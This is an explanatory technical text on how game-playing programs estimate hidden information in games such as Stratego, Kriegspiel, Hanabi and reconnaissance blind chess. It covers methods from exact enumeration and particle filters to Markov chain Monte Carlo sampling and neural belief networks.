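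An announcement about three different switches rules out only one of their eight possible settings, so the first announcement leaves seven eighths of all settings possible. With 100 switches, there are about 1.3 × 10^30 settings before any announcement. Player 2 can easily check a proposed setting by reading through the announcements, but finding one that fits them all means solving 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in computer science. Any solvable 3-SAT problem can come up in this game.

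Solinas and colleagues conclude that no algorithm can always find a fitting history in polynomial time unless P = NP. In polynomial time, the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. P = NP is the unproven, widely doubted claim that every problem whose solutions can be checked in polynomial time can also be solved in polynomial time.

The result shows that no efficient method can work for every game, but it does not show that any particular popular game is hard. In hold'em, any two unseen cards are a possible hand. In Stratego, a program can place the unrevealed Bombs and Flag among the pieces that have not moved, then fill in the rest. Solinas and colleagues prove that a deal consistent with the play so far is also easy to find in trick-taking games such as bridge, Hearts and skat, provided that the players' assumed policies give every legal action some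 probability. Without that condition, a deal could satisfy the rules but still be impossible under the policies.

They also work out that a program can list every history in polynomial time exactly when the number of histories in each public state grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of play. They illustrate mild and rapid growth with variants of poker. If two players get two cards each, doubling the deck from 52 to 104 cards multiplies the number of joint deals by about 17. Keeping 52 cards but giving each player five instead of two raises that number from 1.6 million to 4 trillion.

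A game can meet this condition and still have a list too long to fit in a computer. In skat and Hearts, the number of possible deals is fixed, so it does not grow with the length of play. But Solinas and colleagues say that listing every possibility in either game would take too much memory and time. In skat, three players get ten cards each and two cards lie face down, which allows about 2.8 × 10^15 deals. In Hearts, four players get 13 cards each, which allows about 5.4 × 10^28.

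### What a program can list

In two-player hold'em, a program can list every combination of hidden information. This can also work when moves are hidden, as in the board game Scotland Yard. Detectives have 24 rounds to catch a fugitive, Mr. X, on a map of London. They see his location only in certain rounds, but in every round they see whether he takes a taxi, a bus or the underground. The hidden state is a single location, so the list can't be longer than the number of places on the map. Mr. X can always see the detectives, so there is no second list to combine with theirs.

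*Student of Games* applies one algorithm to both of these games and to chess and Go. Its search repeatedly runs counterfactual regret minimisation, the method DeepStack and ReBeL use, on the part of the game it has explored so far, then adds new public states where further exploration seems useful. Its neural network estimates values from both players' beliefs, as DeepStack's does, and suggests an initial policy for the player about to move. The program trains this network by playing against itself.

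In Scotland Yard, *Student of Games* won 55% of its games against PimBot, the strongest earlier program, even though it ran only 400 simulations per search and PimBot ran ten million. In two-player hold'em, *Student of Games* beat Slumbot by 0.7 big blinds per 100 hands. It was weaker at games with no hidden information, winning only 2 of 400 Go games against AlphaZero, a program designed for such games.

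The Student of Games algorithm has to list every information set in each public state it considers. The Student of Games paper says this can take too much computation in some games. At the start of Stratego, for example, the current version would need a network with 1.4 × 10^33 inputs for each player's beliefs. The paper suggests using a model to generate a sample of possible situations and searching only those.

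In other games, a program can list what is possible from its own point of view but cannot list all the combinations that the players together would have to consider. This is usually true of Fog of War chess, and also of skat, where a player who has just picked up ten cards faces about 43 million possible deals of the other 22. The program can avoid considering anything impossible, but it still has to estimate how likely each possibility is, and it cannot use a method that needs the complete common-knowledge set. Obscuro searches from a few hundred positions drawn from its list and leaves out those that would matter only after several rounds of reasoning about what each player thinks the other thinks.

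At the start of Stratego, there are too many possible setups to list, even from one player's point of view. The same is true of deals in Hearts, where a player sees only their own 13 cards and the other 39 could be divided among the opponents in about 8 × 10^16 ways. Perolat and colleagues judged that existing search methods could not handle the number of possibilities in Stratego, so they built their program, DeepNash, to play without search. Sokota and colleagues kept search but trained a network to generate likely Stratego setups one at a time.

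Listing every possibility can become easier as a game goes on. Once a Stratego opponent has ten unidentified pieces left, there are at most 10! = 3,628,800 ways to assign types to them. With six left, there are at most 720, fewer than the 1,225 hands an opponent may hold before the flop in hold'em.

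## How does a program find hidden states that fit what it has seen?

A program that knows the rules of a game can rule out many hidden states without any training. If there are few enough possibilities, it can track them exactly. After each turn, it lists every position that could have followed and deletes those that don't match what it saw.

*Deep Synoptic Monte Carlo Planning in Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (Clark, 2021) describes Penumbra, a program that keeps such a list. In reconnaissance blind chess, players don't see the opponent's pieces, but before each move they may look at one three-by-three block of squares. They also learn where captures happen.

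White can open with any of the 20 usual chess moves or pass, so Black starts with 21 possible boards. Suppose Black looks at the nine-square block from d2 to f4. Seven of White's moves would change something there: one or two steps by the d, e or f pawn, or a knight move to f3. If Black sees a pawn on e4, only one board remains, but if nothing has changed, 14 remain.

An observation can also rule out boards from earlier turns. Penumbra works back through its old lists and deletes any board that no longer leads to one on the current list.

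Clark replayed 98,000 games and found that in the median game the list of possible boards never exceeded 4,869. Obscuro also uses this method of listing every possible board, which never discards the true position.

### Guessing and checking

In Kriegspiel, an older chess variant, players never see the opponent's pieces. A referee announces captures, checks and illegal attempts to move, but gives few details. *Game-Tree Search with Combinatorially Large Belief States* (Parker, Nau and Subrahmanian, 2005) estimates that after twenty moves, more than 10^13 positions fit a player's observations.

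A program could instead look for a small sample of these positions by *rejection sampling*. It replays the game from the start with its own real moves and random moves for the opponent. If any announcement the referee would make in the replay differs from what it announced in the real game, the program discards the replay and tries again.

Most attempts fail in a long game. If each announcement rules out half of the opponent's possible moves, a random game has a 1 in 2^20 chance (about one in a million) of matching 20 announcements. The program would have to try about 367 million games to collect 350 boards.

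The simulated games that the program keeps have the right probabilities for the policy that chose the opponent's moves. If the moves were chosen at random, the games represent what an opponent who plays at random would probably have done. A program that draws the moves from a realistic policy gets a realistic belief, but it still has to discard nearly all the games it simulates.

A depth-first search wastes less work because it returns to the last hidden move and tries another instead of starting again. The search still takes a lot of computation. Richards, Gupta and colleagues spread the search for Kriegspiel histories over 1,024 processors, which made it more than 500 times faster.

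### Particle filters

A *particle filter* keeps a set of guesses and moves them forward each turn, so the program doesn't have to replay the whole game. Each guess, or *particle*, is one complete hidden state. Silver and Veness use a particle filter in their program POMCP, described in *Monte-Carlo Planning in Large POMDPs* (2010). A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a problem in which one decision-maker acts in a world it can only partly see.

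The filter first draws a fixed number of particles, *K*, from the starting probabilities. After each real action and observation, it updates them as follows.

1. Pick one of the current particles at random.
2. Simulate the real action from that state, which gives a new state and a simulated observation.
3. If the simulated observation matches the real one, add the new state to the next set. Otherwise, discard it.
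4. Repeat until the next set has *K* particles.

The program's belief in a hidden state is the share of particles in that state. If 300 of 1,000 particles put an enemy in a certain corridor, the program gives that a 30% probability. As the number of particles *K* grows, these shares approach the exact belief. The method needs only a simulator, not a formula for the probabilities. In a game with an opponent, the simulator must also choose the opponent's moves.

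### How a filter runs out of particles

Suppose a filter has 10,000 particles and each observation fits one particle in ten. On average, 1,000 particles fit the first observation, 100 also fit the second, 10 also fit the third and one fits all four. If the particles survive independently, there is a 37% chance that none fits all four.

Refilling the set in step 4 can hide the problem. In the game Battleship, the ships never move, so refilling only makes copies. After four observations, the filter may still hold 10,000 particles, all copies of one placement. The program then treats that placement as certain, though it may well be wrong. If no particle fits, step 4 never finishes. Silver and Veness call this loss of variety *particle deprivation*. It happens more slowly when the hidden state keeps changing at random, because copies of the same particle then come to differ.

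Starting with more particles would help without adding bias, but in this example the program would need ten times as many for each further observation.

Silver and Veness instead add altered copies of the surviving particles. In Battleship, POMCP swaps two ships of different sizes, puts two smaller ships in the place of a larger one, or moves up to four ships to random places. It keeps the new arrangement if it is legal. In their version of Pac-Man, where the player senses only nearby ghosts and those in its direct line of sight, POMCP moves one or two ghosts to random places and keeps the new state if it fits the latest observation.

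These changes restore variety but distort the belief, because the new particles resemble the few that survived and are not guaranteed to appear in proportion to their true probability. In the Pac-Man game, a ghost's new position can also contradict an earlier observation.

Penumbra's particles are unusual because each is a set of boards that the opponent might consider possible. Penumbra keeps particles for earlier turns as well as the current one, and refills those for the oldest turns first. If it repeatedly fails to generate a particle that includes any board on its own list of possible boards, it picks one board from the list at random and uses that as the particle. This always produces a particle, but it gives unlikely boards the same chance as likely ones. It also represents the opponent as knowing exactly where every piece is, because the particle contains only one board.

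### Kriegspiel with partly checked boards

Parker and colleagues tested a more drastic remedy: using boards that had to fit only the referee's latest announcement. They wrote three Kriegspiel programs that differed only in how they found boards. Each program had 30 seconds per move, enough to evaluate about 350 boards with the ordinary chess program GNU Chess, and chose the move with the best average result.

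- The *latest-observation* program generated random boards that fit the latest announcement, whether or not they fit earlier ones.
- The *pool* program kept up to 20,000 boards that fit every announcement so far. After each turn, it extended them with the opponent's possible replies and deleted those that no longer fit. It spent spare time searching for more, and if the pool was empty, it moved at random.
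- The *hybrid* program used the same kind of pool, but when the pool held too few boards, it made up the number with boards that fit only the latest announcement.

They left out rejection sampling from the start of the game, which their analysis suggested would be too slow.

| Match | First program won | Second program won | Drawn | Games |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Latest-observation v random moves | 39% | 0% | 61% | 559 |
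| Pool v random moves | 63% | 0% | 37% | 560 |
| Hybrid v random moves | 65% | 0.5% | 35% | 558 |
| Pool v latest-observation | 31% | 0% | 69% | 190 |
| Hybrid v latest-observation | 38% | 0.5% | 61% | 190 |
| Hybrid v pool | 13.3% | 10.7% | 76% | 1,669 |

Fully checked boards were clearly better than boards checked only against the latest announcement. But adding some of these less-checked boards to a shrinking pool still helped. The hybrid program, which did this, won 24% more games than the pool program when the two played each other.

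Parker and colleagues had disagreed among themselves about whether this would happen. Chess has a finite number of positions, and players can reach many of them by different routes. Later in the game, it becomes more likely that at least one route to a given board fits everything the referee has said, and the program can use the board without knowing that route. If every sequence of moves led to a different position, a board that fit the latest announcement would become less likely to fit all the earlier ones as the game went on.

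The results fit this explanation but do not prove it. The hybrid program's lead was only 2.6 percentage points, with a 95% margin of error of about 2.3, so the true advantage could be very small. The hybrid program also never had to move at random, which may account for some of its extra wins. It could not identify which of its added boards were impossible or estimate how likely the others were.

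### Working backwards from later clues

Suppose a dealer puts a card face down and turns it over ten moves later. A depth-first search that starts with the wrong card may try every sequence of ten moves before it finds the mistake. With three choices per move, that is 59,049 sequences.

*Information Set Generation in Partially Observable Games* (Richards and Amir, 2012) avoids this by treating the game's history as a set of blanks that a program can fill in any order. For each point in the game, the program records which facts are true, false or unknown. It picks a blank at random, fills it with an action that could fit, and works out what this implies about earlier and later points. If a blank has no possible action left, the attempt fails. When the face-down card is revealed, the program can fill in the original deal immediately.

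The two methods were tested on Racko, a game in which players try to put numbered cards in order without seeing each other's racks. Each method had 30 seconds for each of ten positions. In the standard 60-card game, where more than ten billion histories can fit a player's observations, the new method found 179 and the depth-first search found none. Across 20 versions of Racko, the depth-first search found nothing in 19, while the new method succeeded in all of them.

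*Modeling Uncertainty* (Morenville and Piette, 2025) uses a simpler form of constraint solving for games like Stratego, where players can see where the pieces are but not what they are. The program keeps a list of possible types for each piece and a count of each type. Suppose three hidden pieces are two Scouts and a Bomb. If one moves, it must be a Scout, because Bombs cannot move. If another moves, the remaining piece must be the Bomb.

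The program makes a complete guess by giving each piece a type in turn. It chooses at random among the types still possible for that piece and updates the lists after each choice. The guess always fits the counts, but the program guesses some arrangements more often than others. If none of the three pieces has moved, the program makes the first one the Bomb half the time, even though it is the Bomb in only one in three arrangements.

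Counting all the arrangements would give the correct one third, but in most games there are too many to count. Morenville and Piette use *belief propagation* to estimate these probabilities. Call the three pieces A, B and C, and start by giving each a 50% chance of being the Bomb. If A is the Bomb, B and C must both be Scouts, which has a probability of 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4. If A is a Scout, exactly one of B and C must be the Bomb, which has a probability of 1/2. A is therefore half as likely to be the Bomb as a Scout, so its chance of being the Bomb is one third.

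With more types, the program passes such estimates back and forth between the pieces and the count for each type until the estimates stop changing. When it updates a piece using one count, it leaves out what it already learned from that count to avoid using the same evidence twice. The resulting probabilities are usually approximate. To guess the hidden state, the program starts with the piece whose type is most certain, draws a type from that piece's probabilities, and recalculates the probabilities for the other pieces.

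### Possible does not mean likely

Exact counting gives a program only the number of possible arrangements. A *uniform belief* assigns each arrangement the same probability. In Stratego, a program can calculate this belief from the piece counts and which pieces have moved.

Seven of the opponent's 40 pieces, the six Bombs and the Flag, cannot move. Suppose *m* pieces have moved, each by one square at a time, and no fight has revealed a piece's type. The seven immobile pieces must be among the 40 − *m* that have not moved, so each unmoved piece has a 6/(40 − *m*) chance of being a Bomb and a 1/(40 − *m*) chance of being the Flag. A piece that has moved is equally likely to be any of the 33 mobile pieces, five of which are Miners, so it has a 5/33 chance of being a Miner.

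| Type | Any piece before the first move | A moved piece, after ten have moved | An unmoved piece, after ten have moved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flag | 2.5% | 0% | 3.3% |
| Bomb | 15% | 0% | 20% |
| Miner | 12.5% | 15.2% | 11.6% |
| Scout | 20% | 24.2% | 18.6% |

If a piece moves several squares at once, the program can mark it as a Scout, since no other piece can do this.

This belief does not account for the reasons behind the opponent's choices. It gives an unmoved piece in the front row the same chance of being the Flag as one in the back row, although few players would place their Flag where it is easiest to attack.

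Suppose a hidden piece starts chasing your Captain, whose type the opponent already knows. Only seven of the 33 mobile pieces outrank a Captain, so a uniform belief gives the chaser a 21% chance of being one of them. If the opponent would always chase with a stronger piece and would bluff with any other mobile piece 10% of the time, the chase raises that chance to 7 ÷ (7 + 26 × 0.1), or 73%, without ruling out any mobile type.

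A raise in poker shifts the odds in the same way. But Nau, Parker and Subrahmanian point out in the book chapter *The Role of Imperfect Information* that a shuffled deck provides starting probabilities, while the opponent's hidden moves in Kriegspiel do not.

A poor assumption about which hidden states are likely can also weaken training. Sokota and colleagues trained a version of their Stratego program on uniformly random setups instead of learned ones, and its improvement leveled off. They attribute this partly to the weakness of random setups and partly to the bad assumptions the program learned about its opponents' pieces. In *MAPLE*, Li, Guei and colleagues (2026) tested a program for Phantom Go, where players cannot see each other's stones. The program won 76.9% of its games when it chose randomly among boards consistent with what it had seen, and 88.45% when a trained network selected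 them.

### When simple constraints were enough

Morenville and Piette tested whether the probabilities from belief propagation helped a program win at two games. The first was a small version of Stratego, with five pieces per player on a five-by-five board. The second was Goofspiel, in which two players each hold cards numbered 1 to 13 and bid them simultaneously for a series of prize cards.

The tested programs chose moves in one of two ways. One method simulated random games after each possible action. The other, which was stronger, built a separate search tree for each guess at the hidden state and chose a move by voting across the trees. For each method, one version drew its guesses using constraints alone and another used belief propagation. Every version made ten guesses per move, and each pair played 1,000 matches.

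| Game | Method for choosing moves | Win rate of constraints alone against belief propagation |
|---|---|---|
| Small Stratego | Random simulations | 49.8% |
| Small Stratego | Search trees | 49.1% |
| Goofspiel | Random simulations | 49.9% |
| Goofspiel | Search trees | 49.1% |

All four results are within the roughly three-point margin of error for 1,000 matches, so the simple constraints did about as well as the computed probabilities. How the program chose its moves mattered more. With constraints alone, the tree search beat the random simulations in 54.9% of small Stratego matches and 78.5% of Goofspiel matches.

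Belief propagation could do little to help in these games. Five pieces of four types have only 60 possible orders. Under the usual rules of Goofspiel, players see each other's bids after making them, so they can work out which cards the opponent has left. Morenville and Piette expect probabilities to matter more in games where uncertainty lasts longer.

The experiment also did not test whether learning from an opponent's choices helps. Belief propagation estimated how often each type appeared among the possible arrangements, but did not account for why the opponent had moved a piece. Neither version would have accounted for the reason behind the chase in the Captain example.

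### Moving from one possible deal to another

Solinas and colleagues use a method that accounts for both the rules and the players' policies. Their *Markov chain Monte Carlo* sampler starts with one possible deal of the cards and repeatedly tries small random changes. It accepts or rejects each change so that, over a long run, it visits each deal in proportion to its probability.

The method was designed for trick-taking games such as bridge and Oh Hell, where players must follow the suit led if they can. Anyone who plays a different suit reveals that they have no cards left in the suit led.

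To find the first deal, the program treats the unseen cards as a flow from suits to players. Cards of a suit can go only to players who may still hold that suit, and each player can receive only as many cards as they have left. Suppose two players hold three unseen cards each, and the six cards are three spades, one heart and two clubs. The first player has no clubs and the second has no hearts. The heart must then go to the first player and both clubs to the second, which leaves two spades for the first player and one for the second. A standard maximum-flow algorithm solves larger cases quickly.

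For each step after that, the program takes a card of one suit from a player and gives them a card of another. It then moves cards between the other players until every hand has the right size and no one holds a suit they have run out of. The deals it can reach in this way are the *neighbours* of the current deal. The program picks one at random and accepts it with probability

min{1, (*P*(new) × *N*(current)) ÷ (*P*(current) × *N*(new))},

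where *P* is the probability that the deal and the players' policies would have produced the play so far, and *N* is the number of neighbours. If it rejects the new deal, it keeps the current one for another step.

For example, suppose the current deal has *P* = 0.2 and six neighbours, and the new one has *P* = 0.1 and four neighbours. The program accepts the new deal with probability (0.1 × 6) ÷ (0.2 × 4) = 0.75. The neighbour counts correct for some deals being easier to reach than others. Because the formula uses only the ratio of the two probabilities, the program never has to add up the probabilities of all the deals.

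Early samples tend to resemble the starting deal, so the program takes some steps before it keeps a sample. Solinas and colleagues prove that the sampler eventually gives the correct probabilities for the assumed policies, but they don't show how many steps this takes. It could take many steps if the likely deals fall into separate groups with only unlikely deals between them.

In Oh Hell, Solinas and colleagues used the sampler to estimate the average result from a public state with 544,320 possible histories. They got a good estimate from 400 samples of 20 steps each, or 8,000 steps in all. The sampler was nearly as accurate as drawing from the exact belief, and more accurate than drawing histories uniformly and weighting them by their probabilities. They caution that better estimates do not necessarily lead to better play.

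## How does a neural network learn a belief?

Solinas and colleagues' card-game sampler needs the players' policies to calculate how likely each deal is. A neural network can instead learn from finished games which hidden states tend to occur with which observations.

When a program plays against itself, it controls both sides, so it can record the complete hidden state at every turn. Each turn gives one training example. The input is everything one player has seen so far, and the correct answer is what that player could not see. A network can then learn beliefs through *supervised learning*, which means training on examples with known answers. People often have to supply the answers, but here the game record contains them, and the program can play as many games as it has time for.

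In the king-or-jack example, where the opponent bluffs with one jack in three, 6,000 deals would give about 3,000 bets with a king and 1,000 with a jack. A network trained on these records will learn to give the king a probability of 3/4 after a bet. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, but the network reaches it without being given the opponent's betting policy. If the policy changed, the network would need training on new games.

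The training records contain cards, not probabilities. To learn probabilities from them, the network minimises the *cross-entropy*, the average of −log(probability given to the truth). If it gives the king a probability *p* after every bet, its cross-entropy is

−(3/4 × ln *p* + 1/4 × ln(1 − *p*)).

The average loss is 0.69 when *p* is 50%, 0.56 when *p* is 75% and 0.79 when *p* is 95%. It is lowest when the prediction matches the true frequency. Overconfidence raises the average because a jack that the network gave a probability of only 5% adds a loss of 3.0.

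### One Flag and two squares

A hidden state usually has many parts, and the simplest network would predict each part separately. Suppose a Stratego opponent has two hidden pieces left, a Flag and a Bomb, and both arrangements are equally likely. The network gives each square a 50% chance of holding the Flag. But if the program then picks a piece for each square independently, it gets two Flags a quarter of the time and two Bombs another quarter, so half of its guesses are impossible even though each prediction was correct.

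The problem gets much worse with more pieces. Before the first move of a full game, a program could give every square the correct average chances, such as 20% for a Scout and 2.5% for the Flag. But if it drew the type of each of the 40 pieces independently, only about one setup in two million would have the right number of every type.

### Separate predictions in the Bayesian Action Decoder

*Bayesian Action Decoder for Deep Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Foerster, Song and colleagues, 2018) describes an early Hanabi program in which two players were trained to cooperate using a belief that both could compute. This *public belief* uses only what both players know, so it covers both hands. Two players with five cards each can start with about 6.2 × 10^13 combinations of hands. The program stores a separate distribution over the 25 kinds of card for each of the ten card positions, or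 250 numbers in all.

The only neural network here chooses the policy. The program calculates the belief using a sampled form of Bayes' rule. Before each action, both players work out the same rule, which gives the action the player to move would take for each hand they might see the other player holding. Both players get the same rule because they share the random numbers the program uses to pick it. After the action, the program draws sample hands from the current belief and checks which of them would have led to that action.

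Suppose your teammate hints which of your cards are red, and your newest card is not one of them. In 200 of the sampled hands, your newest card is a white 1, and the rule would have produced the same hint in 150 of those. The program therefore multiplies the weight of a white 1 in that position by 0.75. If your newest card is a white 4 in 100 of the samples, and the rule would have produced the hint in only five of them, the program multiplies the weight of a white 4 by 0.05. Foerster and colleagues used 3,000 sampled hands per update in training and 20,000 in the final tests.

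The program also has to combine this evidence with hints and card counts. If you know from hints that one of your cards is the only red 5, none of your other cards can be a red 5, but separate predictions would miss this. The program therefore repeats the following correction:

new belief that position *i* holds card *c* ∝ (copies of *c* remaining − expected copies in the other positions) × (1 if the hints allow it, otherwise 0) × (weight from past actions).

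In the example, the other positions already account for the one remaining red 5, so the first factor becomes zero.

This correction does not solve the problem of the two squares, because the probabilities can be right for each position while the combinations are wrong. With one Flag and one Bomb, the correction for each square subtracts the half a Flag expected in the other, which leaves half a Flag. The predictions stay at 50% each, and independent draws still produce an impossible pair, two Flags or two Bombs, half the time.

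The approximation still worked well in Hanabi. The program averaged 24.174 points out of 25, compared with 23.37 for FireFlower, the best hand-written program for two players that Foerster and colleagues found. The players developed a convention in which a hint of "red" or "yellow" meant that the teammate's newest card was playable. The teammate played that card next in over 80% of cases. A belief based only on the literal meaning of hints would miss this extra meaning. Foerster and colleagues estimate that about 40% of the information players had about their hands came from such conventions.

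### Filling in the hidden items in order

An *autoregressive model* avoids impossible combinations by predicting one item at a time and taking its earlier choices into account. For hidden items *x*_1 to *x*_n and a player's observations *o*, it uses

P(*x*_1, …, *x*_n | *o*) = P(*x*_1 | *o*) × P(*x*_2 | *x*_1, *o*) × … × P(*x*_n | *x*_1, …, *x*_(n−1), *o*).

This is the chain rule of probability, which holds exactly for any distribution and any order of items. Only the network's estimate of each factor is approximate.

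The network gives the first of the two Stratego squares a 50% chance of holding the Flag. If the program draws the Flag there, the network predicts a Bomb for the second square with a probability close to 100%. If the program draws a Bomb, the network predicts the Flag. Each of the two possible arrangements comes up about half the time. The cross-entropy for the pair is ln 2, or 0.69, compared with ln 4, or 1.39, when the network predicts each square independently.

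Hu, Lerer and colleagues (2021), in *Learned Belief Search*, applied this to a Hanabi player's own hand. Their network first reads the player's observations in order with an LSTM, a type of recurrent network that updates a memory at each step. A second LSTM then predicts the cards from oldest to newest. At each step it receives a summary of the observations and the card it has just predicted. Its loss is the sum of the losses for the individual cards,

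−Σ log P(*c*_i | observations, *c*_1, …, *c*_(i−1)).

There are up to 25^5, or about 9.8 million, possible ordered five-card hands, but the network outputs only 25 probabilities at a time. This matters more as hands get larger. SPARTA, an earlier program that searches with an exact belief, took 215 seconds per game with five-card hands and 1,747 seconds with six, and it ran out of its 64 gigabytes of memory with seven. The program with the learned belief took 47, 42 and 58 seconds per game with five, six and seven cards.

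The policy stayed fixed while the belief network trained. Simulators kept using the policy to play new games, so the belief network rarely trained on the same game often enough to memorise it. When Hu and colleagues had 24 hours to train both networks, the best split was about 18 hours for the policy and six for the belief network. With more time, the policy kept improving, but the program as a whole played worse because its belief was poor.

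The chain rule doesn't make the network obey the rules of the game, so the network has to learn from examples that a hand can't contain two copies of a card when only one is left. Hu and colleagues therefore discard sampled hands that contradict what the player knows, and their program falls back on its blueprint if too few hands remain. A complete failure of the belief caused this fallback in one game in 1,000 when the search simulated games to the end, and in about one in 12,000 when it stopped earlier. Hu and colleagues suspect that the longer simulations led the program to choose moves that led to situations rare in the training games.

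### The belief network of Ataraxos

The Stratego program Ataraxos has the largest belief network of this kind in the sources discussed here. Sokota and colleagues first trained the networks that arrange and move its pieces. They then generated a stream of games between copies of the program and trained the belief network to predict the true type of each hidden opposing piece in every position.

The input consists of 487 ten-by-ten grids of numbers, with one number per square of the board.

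| Grids | Contents |
|---|---|
| 12 | The player's own pieces, by type |
| 24 | Probability of each type for each piece if both sides had chosen their setups and moves at random, from each player's point of view |
| 7 | Which squares are empty, which pieces are hidden or have moved, and how close the game is to its move limits |
| 66 | Which types of piece each piece has threatened, fled from or passed up a chance to attack |
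| 142 | Where captured pieces started, where they died and what caused it |
| 104 | Which pieces have protected others, and against what |
| 100 | The starting square of each piece |
| 32 | The last 32 moves, one per grid |

The random-play probabilities give the network much of what the rules and piece counts imply, so it mainly needs to learn how the opponent's choices change the odds. The threat grids record the kind of evidence that matters in the Captain example. When a hidden piece moves next to a Captain whose type is public, the program marks that piece as having threatened a Captain. The mark stays with the piece for the rest of the game, even after the move is no longer among the last 32.

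The network is a *transformer*, the type of network that also underlies most language models. It has two parts.

1. The *encoder* turns each of the 92 squares that a piece can occupy into a list of 512 numbers. In each of six layers, it updates every square's list using information from the other squares. This operation is called *attention*, and the network learns how much weight to give each square. A hidden piece in the back row can then have a different representation depending on whether the pieces around it have moved.
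2. The *decoder* receives the encoder's results only for squares with hidden opposing pieces. It goes through those squares row by row and predicts one piece type at a time, using the types already filled in. It has four blocks of layers.

To guess the hidden pieces during a game, the program draws a type from the first prediction, feeds it back into the decoder, and continues until it has assigned a type to every piece. It can repeat this to get as many complete guesses as it needs.

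During training, the decoder receives the true types of the earlier pieces, even when it would have predicted others, a method called *teacher forcing*. This lets the network learn from all the hidden pieces in a position at once, because no prediction depends on an earlier draw. But in play, the decoder has to continue from its own draws. If it draws an unlikely type early, it may have to complete a setup unlike any in its training games.

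The belief network has 57.1 million parameters, almost four times as many as the network that chooses moves. Sokota and colleagues trained it for four days on four H100 graphics processors, a seventh of the processor time they used for reinforcement learning. They used *dropout*, which sets a random 20% of certain values inside the network to zero during training. This makes the network less likely to rely on narrow combinations of clues. They chose it because human opponents play differently from Ataraxos and can reach positions that its own games rarely produce.

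The network receives the last 32 moves as input, and its other information about the past comes from features its designers chose. Sokota and colleagues found that belief models became much stronger for the same amount of computation when they alternated attention across the board with either attention across time or a recurrent network. This makes sense for Stratego, because a player can reveal a piece's identity through a long series of small choices that no prepared feature captures. The same change brought no comparable gain for the network that chooses moves, because the extra memory and running time slowed its training.

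Ataraxos uses the same general approach in other games, with a different list of items to predict.

| Game | What the network predicts at each step | Parameters | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stratego | Type of the next hidden piece | 57.1 million | 4 H100s, 4 days |
| Barrage Stratego, with 8 pieces per player | Type of the next hidden piece | 56.9 million | 1 H100, 2 days |
| Hanabi | Next card in the player's own hand | about 7 million | 1 L40, 1 day |
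| Dou dizhu | Which of the other two players holds the next card | 3.3 million | 4 H100s, 8 hours |

Hu and colleagues designed the Hanabi network. In dou dizhu, a player can work out which cards are unseen but not who has them, so the network assigns the cards to players one by one, from the highest rank to the lowest, and never has to predict what a card is.

### Generating the moves that led to a state

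A program can also generate the game's history instead of its current state. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (2026) uses a transformer that outputs a sequence of actions, one symbol per action, including random events such as deals. Playing these actions by the game's rules produces a complete state. In Fog of War chess, such a network would fill in the opponent's unseen moves in order, whereas a network like Ataraxos's would fill in the squares.

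With a list of actions, the designer doesn't have to decide how to describe the hidden state of each new game. The list also records how the opponent reached a position, which can affect what the opponent knows.

The right training target depends on the search that will use the samples. If the search assumes that the opponent has followed a known policy, the network should generate each state in proportion to its full probability under that policy. If the search lets the opponent opt out for a payoff, as in the safe method of Burch and colleagues, each state's weight should include only the probabilities of chance events and one player's actions. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* keeps training the belief network during search, because the belief must change as the policy does.

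### Scoring a list of candidates

If a program has a list of possible states, a network can learn to score them. Every state on the list obeys the rules, so the network only has to estimate how likely each one is. But it can't choose a state that isn't on the list. This is a minor limitation in reconnaissance blind chess, where a program can usually list every possible board. In Stratego, a few dozen setups chosen at random from the 1.4 × 10^33 possible would probably include none that looked much like the real one.

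*Neural Network-based Information Set Weighting for Playing Reconnaissance Blind Chess* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2024) trains a scoring network on 582,450 recorded games. Like self-play, these records provide the true board at every turn, and they come from many different players. The network's input contains one player's observations from the last 20 turns, and the opponent's name if the opponent is one of the 50 most common in the data.

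The network turns the observations into a list of 512 numbers, which serves as a point in a 512-dimensional space. It does the same for each possible board. Training moves the true board closer to the observations than the false ones. Because the main part of the network processes both kinds of input, it is called a *Siamese network*. Its training examples are triplets of an observation history, the true board and one false board, and the loss for each is

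max(*d*_true − *d*_false + 1, 0),

where each *d* is the distance from the observations. If the true board is at distance 3 and the false one at 3.5, the loss is 0.5. Once the false board is at distance 4 or more, the loss is zero and the network learns nothing further from that triplet.

Many false boards are so implausible that the network quickly learns to reject them. To keep the examples difficult, Bertram and colleagues drew several false boards at a time and used only the one closest to the observations. They began with three and drew more whenever progress stalled. Training took 61 hours on one graphics processor.

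The Siamese network ranked the true board first 52.9% of the time and in the top half 98% of the time in games it had not trained on, where the average list had about 1,100 boards. A more conventional network received the observations together with one board and estimated whether that board was the true one. It ranked the true board first 48.8% of the time. It also had to process the whole observation history again for every board, while the Siamese network processed it only once.

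The success rate depended heavily on the opponent. It was 93% against a program called attacker, which follows a few fixed plans, and 39% against StrangeFish2, the highest-rated program at the time. Against a player that moves at random, it was 28%, far better than a blind guess. Random players often try illegal moves, which leave the board unchanged, and the network had learned to predict this.

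The distances show which boards are more likely, but they are not probabilities. Unlike cross-entropy, the triplet loss gives the network no reason to make a board that is twice as likely exactly twice as good by any measure. The program converts distances to weights with the formula

weight of board *i* = exp(−*d*_i/*t*) ÷ Σ_j exp(−*d*_j/*t*),

where *t* is a setting called the temperature. Suppose there are two boards and one is 5 units further away. The closer board gets 99% of the weight at *t* = 1, 62% at *t* = 10 and 52% at *t* = 50. Bertram and colleagues chose between settings by playing games, and 10 did best. The finished program ranked fifth on the game's public leaderboard.

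The program also uses the weights to decide where to look before each move. For each three-by-three block, it adds up the weights of the boards that would produce each possible result. If two results are equally likely, looking there will rule out half of the weight on average. If one result has a probability of 90% and the other 10%, looking will rule out only 18% on average. The program checks the 100 most likely boards and looks at the block that should rule out the most weight.

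### Learning to score during self-play

MAPLE, Li and colleagues' Phantom Go program, also uses a Siamese network but does not need a collection of recorded games. It trains this network alongside the one that evaluates moves and positions, using the same self-play games. Before each move, MAPLE generates 50 random boards that fit what the player has seen. It measures how far each board is from the player's last eight turns of observations and gives the closest five to its search.

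Li and colleagues tested this approach in Phantom Go and in Dark Hex, where two players try to connect opposite sides of a board without seeing each other's stones. They compared it with a version that used five random boards in both training and test games.

| Game | Win rate with random boards | Win rate with the closest boards |
|---|---|---|
| Phantom Go, nine-by-nine board | 76.9% | 88.5% |
| Dark Hex, eleven-by-eleven board | 60.8% | 82.2% |

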